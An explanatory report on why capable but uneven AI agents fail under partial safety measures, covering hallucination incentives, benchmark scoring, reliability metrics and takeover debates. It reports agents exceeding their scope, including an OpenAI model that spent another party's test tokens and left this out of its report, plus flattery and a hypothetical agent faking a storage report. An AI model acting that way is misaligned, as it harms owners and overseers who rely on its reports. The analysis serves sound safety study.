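# How AI systems that are capable but not general fail when their safety measures are incomplete

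## Which systems are capable but not general, and why study their failures?

A capable but not general AI system performs at or above expert level on many hard tasks but fails at others that a competent person could do. The leading language models of 2026 fit this description, as do the products companies build from them to write software, do research and serve customers. Developers and operators add safety measures to these systems, but these cover only part of what can go wrong.

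Researchers call a system's capabilities jagged when it is very good at some tasks but weak at others that look easier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives examples of both. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. Yet models often miscounted the objects in a scene, and adding irrelevant information to a maths problem could sharply reduce their accuracy. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

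Human abilities are uneven too, but people know roughly which ones go together. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost always count the chairs in a photograph, so an employer who has seen the proof does not test the counting. This kind of inference is unreliable for AI systems, yet people tend to use it when they decide how much work to give them.

What these systems can do also changes quickly. Models in 2026 routinely do work that the best models of 2024 could not. Bengio and colleagues report that, within about a year, AI systems went from reliably finishing some programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes to finishing some that take about half an hour. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and they list maths problems that need novel insight among the things most experts thought general-purpose AI could not do. By July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled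 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same post was about Sol's low scores on puzzle games that members of the public can solve.

### A disputed boundary with general intelligence

Those games make up ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark used in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is a foundation whose tests aim to measure the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, infer the goal, work out the rules and plan a route to the end. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 1% for two capable models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5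 (0.43%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.18%).

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that sets which tools it can reach and what it retains from one request to the next. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $19,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard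 harness.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between providers, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI had argued the opposite in July. It reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game once the software retained Sol's reasoning and compressed long conversations, while no frontier model got past the first level in the official harness. The Next Web notes that any developer can call these features, but adds that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. It also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like gain is smaller but still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

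The higher figure matters at least as much as the lower one for judging safety. Operators deploy models inside harnesses, often elaborate ones, so a test of the bare model can understate what the whole system can do.

Neither score settles whether Astra is general. ARC Prize states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite end points, unlike most situations outside them. However, when Astra ran in the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concedes that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. Astra's performance remained uneven in other tests, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The Next Web reports that it improved on long knowledge-work tasks but got worse at banking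 support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual picture behind the word "general" as a single line from lesser to greater intelligence, with narrow AI below the human level and AGI roughly at it. A system that beats the median person at unfamiliar games but does worse than older models at banking support has no obvious place on that line. Two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system is general. An operator deciding what to let the system do needs to know which tasks it fails at, and calling it general or not gives little of that information.

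### Agents and the measures around them

Much of the risk comes from agents, which are models that use tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and the user then states a goal in ordinary language. An agent may carry an error through several further steps before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's error has no effect until someone believes it. Bengio and colleagues say agents pose heightened risks because people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. They note that even a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task.

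A safety measure is anything meant to prevent, catch or limit harmful behaviour, including training, instructions, permissions, filters, isolation from other computers, and human review. A partial safety measure works for some situations or behaviours but not others. Human review, for example, catches obvious errors, but Bengio and colleagues warn that users come to trust wrong outputs that are fluent and confident. Testing before release is also partial, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and so may behave differently when tested. Nearly every measure in use today is partial. Operators can still reasonably use these measures, provided they know what each one fails to cover.

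### Mistakes, unintended goals and misuse

Harm from these systems has three main sources, which need different remedies. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up storage space on its servers.

- An honest mistake: the agent takes a live customer database for an old copy and deletes it. It was doing the task it had been given, and got a fact wrong.
- Pursuit of an unintended goal: the agent alters the storage report so that it shows more free space. Nothing was wrong with its picture of the servers, but the result it worked towards was a good-looking report, which is not what the company wanted.
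- Misuse: an employee with a grudge tells the agent to delete the database, and it complies.

Better information might have prevented the mistake, but not the altered report, which resulted from what the agent's training rewarded. To guard against the employee, the company needs access controls and a system that refuses some instructions. In practice, an investigator may struggle to tell a mistake from an unintended goal, because both can result in the same deleted files.

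Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and they count both unreliable output and loss of control as malfunctions. This report is mainly about mistakes and unintended goals. Misuse is relevant mostly where it exposes a gap in the safety measures that could also let a malfunction through.

OpenAI has tried to measure one form of the unintended-goal problem. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The improvement is striking if it holds up, but OpenAI produced the figures itself, using a test it designed with one past incident in mind.

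### Danger without generality

One argument for studying these systems is that strength in a single dangerous area is enough to make an AI system dangerous. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of an ill-intentioned expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon. The expert needs a model with powerful biological capabilities, and its ability at unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday, makes no difference. The same is true of large-scale cyberattacks. According to the article, if progress stays uneven across abilities, the first risks to whole societies should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The article adds that disputes over the definition of AGI give people an excuse to ignore the subject, because a distant and ill-defined threshold is easy to dismiss.

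Most of these examples are cases of misuse, so they support the argument about misuse better than the one about malfunctions. One exception is the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a malfunction that Transformer thinks may have played a significant role in several suicides. In that case, the model's ability to please people caused harm without anyone directing the model to do so.

The article also concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. Whether it does largely depends on how strictly "loss of control" is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for that. An agent that leaves its permitted area for a weekend before its operator shuts it down falls well short of this definition. Even if it is not general, it can still damage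 other people's property during that time.

### Will the first general systems be full of faults?

The other argument is about future systems. A computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as titotal believes that even the first AI systems to qualify as general will be full of faults. If so, AI systems will still combine great ability with odd failures after AGI arrives, and experience with today's systems will stay relevant for longer.

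*The bullseye framework*, titotal's summary of several earlier essays, argues that we should expect AGI to be flawed unless there is a good reason to think otherwise, because all complex software has bugs and all human beings have mental flaws. It adds that development removes only the faults that hurt a system in the work it was built for. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories, for example, never harmed his chess. Nor can a system simply correct itself, because it would have to rely on the same faulty reasoning. A mind that is certain the earth is flat will respond to each new piece of evidence with a more elaborate theory.

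The argument is against the prediction that an early AGI could seize control of the world. titotal expects AI to remain for a long time either a "flawed tool", which harms people by accident or through misuse, or a "warning shot", which attempts a takeover, fails and puts everyone on guard. Another of the essays uses simple models to explore why systems might attack prematurely. The premises are plausible, but they establish only that some faults will remain, not how serious those faults will be. Faults don't always prevent success, since flawed people have succeeded at many things.

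One forum commenter objected that the first version will be a mess, but nobody was worried about that version. The first version that runs well enough to do much will have been through many rounds of debugging, the commenter argued, and by then it may be good enough to be a threat. The commenter gave the example of the board game Go, where AI went from beating some good players to being clearly better than the best within a few months. Another commenter doubted that weaknesses would persist, since [GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in almost everything at once].

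titotal answered that debugging in one domain guarantees nothing in another, and that there is a wide gap between being able to attempt an attack and being able to win. Go was a special case, because a program can play against itself at machine speed. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected, partly because they have to cope with freak events, and titotal thinks most of the steps in a takeover would look more like driving.

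Evidence since then partly supports each side. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is the kind of sudden progress the commenters had in mind, though it came in closed games with fixed rules, where titotal had allowed that learning could be fast. Astra's losses on more ordinary work suggest that weaknesses can survive, or even appear, while a model improves elsewhere. Both sides accept that there will be a period when systems are capable enough to act but too faulty to trust, and they disagree mainly about how long it will last.

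Even a long one would have drawbacks as well as benefits, because a fault that would ruin an AI's plan for world domination can also disrupt routine work on a company's servers. Another commenter objected to titotal's suggestion that bugs are good for safety, arguing that safety research exists because AI systems depart from the behaviour people want. titotal agreed and changed the passage.

A fault does that kind of damage only when three conditions are met. The system reaches a wrong conclusion about the facts or about what its operator wants, people have given it the tools and permissions to act on that conclusion, and the safeguard misses the action, usually because its designers had some other failure in mind. For example, the storage agent mistakes the live database for an old copy. It has permission to delete files because its job requires it. The company's filter misses the deletion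 because it checks for malicious commands, and this is an ordinary one.

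## Why do systems that solve hard problems still reach wrong conclusions?

A person who could write the company's software would probably have avoided the storage agent's mistake by checking the database first or asking someone. Language models do not reliably do either, largely because their training can reward an unfounded answer as much as a careful one, and sometimes more.

A capable system can reach a wrong conclusion in at least five ways. It may guess when it is unsure, rely on a cue that held in training but not in use, agree with a mistaken user, make a wrong assumption about an unclear instruction, or build on an early mistake. Bengio and colleagues provide a table that classifies reliability problems by what visibly goes wrong: hallucination (a plausible falsehood, usually stated with confidence), failures of basic reasoning, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools,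 and conflicts between agents. The table omits agreeing with the user and unclear instructions, although either can lead to failures that it does list.

The table also covers simple inability, which the five ways leave out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though there is only one. Models receive text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A better model can fix this kind of error, but the other causes are harder to remove because even a very capable model can have learned to guess.

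### Where guesses come from

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

The paper has four authors, three of them at OpenAI, and its explanation follows the two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. The paper proves that even a model trained only on true statements will produce some false ones about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

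The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, and sort it using the model: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must be giving substantial probability to false statements, and it will therefore produce some of them. In symbols:

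error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of errors. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it misclassifies about half the statements it is tested on, and nearly every birthday it produces will be wrong.

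For arbitrary facts, the paper turns this into a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that appeared only once to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many places, whereas a private person's birthday may appear only in a single obituary.

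These results apply to base models, which have only been through pretraining. They do not make hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Developers have reduced the guessing in the second stage of training, called post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models hinders this work.

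Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first leaves the rest blank and scores 60. The second guesses and scores about 68, but gives about 32 wrong answers. A leaderboard that counts correct answers ranks the second model higher. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

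Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as several national exams have done, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Each question would include a stated confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

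A model with probability p of being right then gains p points on average from correct answers and loses (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) from wrong ones. Its expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score if the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 |
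| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75 or above, the model does better to say that it doesn't know. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would already pay at 67% confidence.)

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the job. Somebody collecting ideas for a product name can tolerate many bad answers, but an agent about to delete a database should be almost certain. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to apply one level of caution to every test, and no level will suit them all. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty added to the main benchmarks, such as the software-engineering test SWE-bench, rather than to another hallucination test. Developers would have little reason to care about a good result on a specialist test if the same behaviour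 lowered their ranking on every famous one.

The arithmetic applies to a test-taker that knows how likely it is to be right. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will keep answering when it should abstain. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models' internal activity carries information about whether their answers are correct, which could help improve calibration. But post-training can damage calibration. The paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

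Public leaderboards put developers under pressure to produce models that guess, but they don't force them to. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the leaderboards do, if it accepts a lower headline score.

### Cues that stop working

A penalty for wrong answers does little when the model has learned to be confident for the wrong reason. One example comes from a simpler kind of AI, a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied the model, and it looked accurate in the company's internal validation. But in a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against their own hospital's records and found that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

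One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. An antibiotic order is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records, because doctors give antibiotics to patients they think are infected, but it is nearly useless as an early warning because the doctor already suspects the infection by then. A model can score well on past cases by relying on signs that staff already suspected infection, and then fail on the patients staff have overlooked, who are the ones it was meant to find.

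Language models learn from far more varied material, but the same thing can happen to them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Most text about lead describes it as heavy, and a model that follows this association will answer "lead" without comparing the weights. A similar cause may explain why models get some maths problems wrong once someone adds an irrelevant detail. Nearly every number in an ordinary exercise matters, so using all of them usually works, but it gives a wrong answer when one of them is irrelevant.

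Bengio and colleagues report that leading models can pass medical exams, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Misleading cues are only one possible explanation, but the difference between exam questions and patients' questions could matter, because an examiner has already picked out the relevant symptoms.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a cue. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. If every training task that ended with a tidy storage report also ended with more free space, the agent may have learned to produce tidy reports. Nobody can tell which goal it learned until it meets a task where it can produce a tidy report without freeing any space. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of research on agents,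 *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that an agent trained only on records of past behaviour may act unpredictably when its surroundings differ even slightly from those records. Operators can best protect themselves by testing the agent on cases from the place where it will work, including cases in which the usual cues are absent.

### Agreeing with the user

A user's opinion can also mislead a model. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model trained this way may learn to treat the user's beliefs as evidence of what is true.

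GPT-4o's flattery came to public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to the model and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Flattering answers got good ratings, so the new signal rewarded flattery even though OpenAI had not intended it to.

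The same tendency is harder to notice in technical work. Suppose an engineer tells an agent that a fault "must be in the payment code". An agent inclined to agree may find something there to change, report success and leave the real fault unfixed. The engineer is less likely to question the diagnosis after suggesting it. People are also weak checkers in general. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

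Users often know things that the model can't, so training it to disagree more would not solve this. The engineer, for example, may have seen the payment code fail that morning. A good assistant has to separate what the user has observed from what they only suspect, but a thumbs-up does not record which one the answer relied on.

### Filling gaps in an instruction

Instructions never cover everything, so an agent always has to infer some of what its operator means. This went wrong in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to OpenAI, the institute asked agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden marker. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. The agents also had live internet access to download tools, but nobody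 told them explicitly what else they could or could not do with it. While looking for a way into the simulated network, Sol took two actions that the institute had not authorised.

The institute names the missing instruction only as a potential contributing cause. A human security tester would normally assume that a list of permitted targets is complete and that internet access granted for downloads is only for downloads. An agent that treats anything not forbidden as permitted will reach a different conclusion from the same instructions. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards to measure its full ability, so keeping the model within its limits depended more than usual on the instructions.

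An agent could ask instead of assuming, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a request for clarification, which leaves the work unfinished. An agent that assumes the convenient answer often finishes the task, and the grader may have no way to detect the assumption. Many agents also work for long periods with nobody available to reply.

### Building on an early mistake

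A language model produces each step of its work from the text so far, including its own earlier steps. Once an agent has written that a database is an old copy, it may treat that claim as fact in later steps. Qi and colleagues note that a minor error early in an agent's work can cascade into actions with serious effects. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

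A second agent may not catch the first agent's mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe research systems in which a lead agent divides a question among several assistants, and warn that errors can spread from one agent to the next. If all the agents run on the same model, they may also fail in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Some agents review their decisions. Qi and colleagues describe agents as having a reflection stage, in which the agent looks for errors and calls in a person when its confidence drops. This helps only if the agent really checks its decision. If it instead finds a new reason for what it has already decided, its confidence will rise and it will not call anyone.

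### A wrong conclusion about permission

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how, on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model spent tokens from someone else's wallet to complete a task. The model, an internal research version from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, had to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there requires a fee in test tokens, which have little real value. The model had no wallet with tokens and no permission to spend any. After failing to obtain free tokens, it searched for wallets whose access details were public, found one with enough tokens and used it to pay the fees. It then reported the task as complete without mentioning whose tokens it had spent. OpenAI discovered the spending three months later.

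The model was allowed to devise its own way to complete the task, but not to spend from wallets it happened to find, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). The model noticed the problem without prompting. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) recounts from its logged reasoning that it asked whether it had permission, answered that the details were public and that anyone could steal the funds at any time, and decided to go ahead. Later it asked whether using the funds was ethical and reasoned that they were "effectively abandoned". Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* places this second question before the payment, when the model could still have stopped.

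The model correctly reasoned that the access details were public and the tokens were worth almost nothing. But it guessed that the owner had abandoned them, and the logs quoted in the press contain no sign that it tried to confirm this. Even if every premise had been true, the conclusion would not have followed. An unlocked bicycle is easy to take and may be nearly worthless, but it still belongs to someone. The model's reasoning began with whether it was allowed to spend the tokens, but addressed only whether spending them would hurt anyone. OpenAI's own report, which Grigera Naón quotes, similarly concludes that the model relied on its own estimate of the harm when it needed the owner's consent.

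That is an error of reasoning. Two facts suggest that the model also had a wrong goal. It changed its argument between the first question and the second, but both arguments led to the answer that let it finish. It also left the spending out of its final report. An agent that sincerely believed the payment was acceptable would have had no reason to hide it, though it might have omitted it as a minor detail, since agents' summaries leave out many things. Training could have produced such a goal if graders rewarded finished tasks without seeing how the model finished them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks cheating became more likely in OpenAI's agents this way.

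The logs alone are not enough to settle the matter, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its behaviour. Published incidents are also a biased sample, since a model that asked itself the same question and stopped would not have appeared on OpenAI's list. The wallet incident was not unique, though. Forlini describes another case on that list in which a model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical and carried on.

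To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could describe the wallet to the same model and ask whether another agent may spend the tokens, when the answer doesn't affect the model's own task. If the model answers yes, it has misunderstood permission, and clearer instructions might help. If it answers no, it understands permission well enough but disregards it when a task depends on it, so what training rewards would need to change. The present evidence best supports a combination of both faults, in which the model reasoned badly about permission and its errors favoured finishing the task.

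Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI has since added protections to keep models off the internet during similar tests. These would stop the payment whether the model had misjudged what it was allowed to do or disregarded it.

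## Does greater capability bring greater reliability?

Newer models make fewer mistakes on average, and companies usually look at that average first when choosing an agent. But the storage agent's owner also needs to know whether it will handle next month's clean-up as well as this month's, and whether it will detect the problem if it doesn't, and a good average doesn't guarantee either.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured these qualities separately from the success rate. The Princeton University team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little.

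### What the Princeton study measured

The agents worked through two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and in its airline tasks the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

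Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. At that setting, differences between runs came from technical causes, such as rounding errors that vary with server load. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so randomness may have affected their results more. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details of the software around the agent, such as date formats.

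The team used the results to calculate scores between 0 and 1 for four dimensions of reliability drawn from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instruction |
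| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

The main consistency measure considers only whether each run succeeds. If p is the share of an agent's runs that succeed on a given task, then:

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. The steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest. Its p is always 1 or 0, so (2p − 1)² is always 1 and it scores 1. The erratic agent has an even chance of solving each task, so its p is always 0.5, (2p − 1)² is always 0, and it scores 0.

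An ordinary leaderboard would rank these agents equal, but an operator would have to use them differently. The operator can learn which tasks the steady agent fails at and give those to a person. The erratic agent has no safe set of tasks, because its failures come from variation between runs (the part of a model's error that researchers call error-incoherence). Retrying helps only if somebody can tell a good result from a bad one, because in five attempts the erratic agent succeeds at least once on 97% of tasks but all five times on only 3%.

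Five runs is a small sample for measuring consistency. A very inconsistent agent will sometimes succeed four or five times out of five by luck, so its measured score will average about 0.2 instead of 0, making it look somewhat more consistent than it is.

The team measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. To measure predictability, the team asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. They then checked the ratings for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. The overall predictability score uses the average squared difference between confidence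 and outcome, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

To calculate the safety score, the team multiplies the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracts the result from 1. An agent that made a severe breach in 1% of tasks would score 0.99, which looks excellent but could mean a thousand wrong payments in every hundred thousand. The team therefore reports safety separately and averages only the other three dimensions into its overall score.

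### What improved and what did not

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, and the newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for calibration and safety. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent may therefore estimate its overall success rate well and still fail to identify which of its answers are wrong.

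Most models handled tool failures and format changes well. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, and some models struggled far more than others. This is odd, because a person who can work around a broken booking system would hardly be confused by "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. The team suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more.

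The formula may also explain part of this. A weak model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, while a better model that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04. A model can therefore become less consistent as it starts to solve harder tasks, and regain consistency only when it solves them nearly every time. The inconsistency still matters, because operators will give the better model work that they would not have given the weak one.

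The study has several other limits. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do, and the team tried only one harness for each. The result also depends heavily on the benchmark, with reliability improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each accounts for nearly 4% of the result. A language model judged the safety breaches and may have made mistakes. The overall score depends on weights that the team calls subjective, and an earlier version of the paper miscalculated consistency, an error the team has since corrected. The study is good evidence that accuracy can rise without consistency rising too, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is in everyday work.

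### How small errors add up

Inconsistency causes more failures as jobs get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will complete the job 90% of the time.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
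| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with a tenth of another's error rate can do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success, as the table's diagonals show. The difference between two such agents is easy to miss in short tests. Agents that are 99% and 99.9% accurate per step both usually succeed on a ten-step task, but on a 1,000-step job the first almost always fails, while the second succeeds more than a third of the time.

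This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real jobs also don't divide into equal steps, so researchers usually measure their length by how long a person would take to do them.

### A half-life for agents

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent should complete half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it should complete 80% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the evaluation nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models, gives both horizons for more than a dozen systems. METR runs each agent on over a hundred software tasks, plots its success against the time human experts needed, and fits a curve to the results. The horizons do not measure how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times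 faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails during the next minute of human working time, given that it has not failed yet. Ord supposed that this rate is constant for each agent, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in any minute. An agent then has a half-life h, equal to its 50% horizon, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

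success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

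Ord's model would follow naturally if tasks consisted of many small subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task. The model would also suggest that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

METR's measurements for several models can be used to test whether the hazard is constant. On the original version of METR's task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the hazard were constant, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The table adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, and two OpenAI models. The OpenAI figures are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), where a forum user took them from METR's report on GPT-5.

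| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All four measured figures are below the prediction. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Noise could explain any one of the gaps, and the four are not independent tests because the models attempted many of the same tasks.

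### Why the 80% horizon falls short

The constant-hazard model assumes that each hour of human work carries the same risk of failure for the agent, whatever the work is. Jagged capabilities make this unlikely. An agent may find one task easy and another nearly impossible, even though both take a person two hours.

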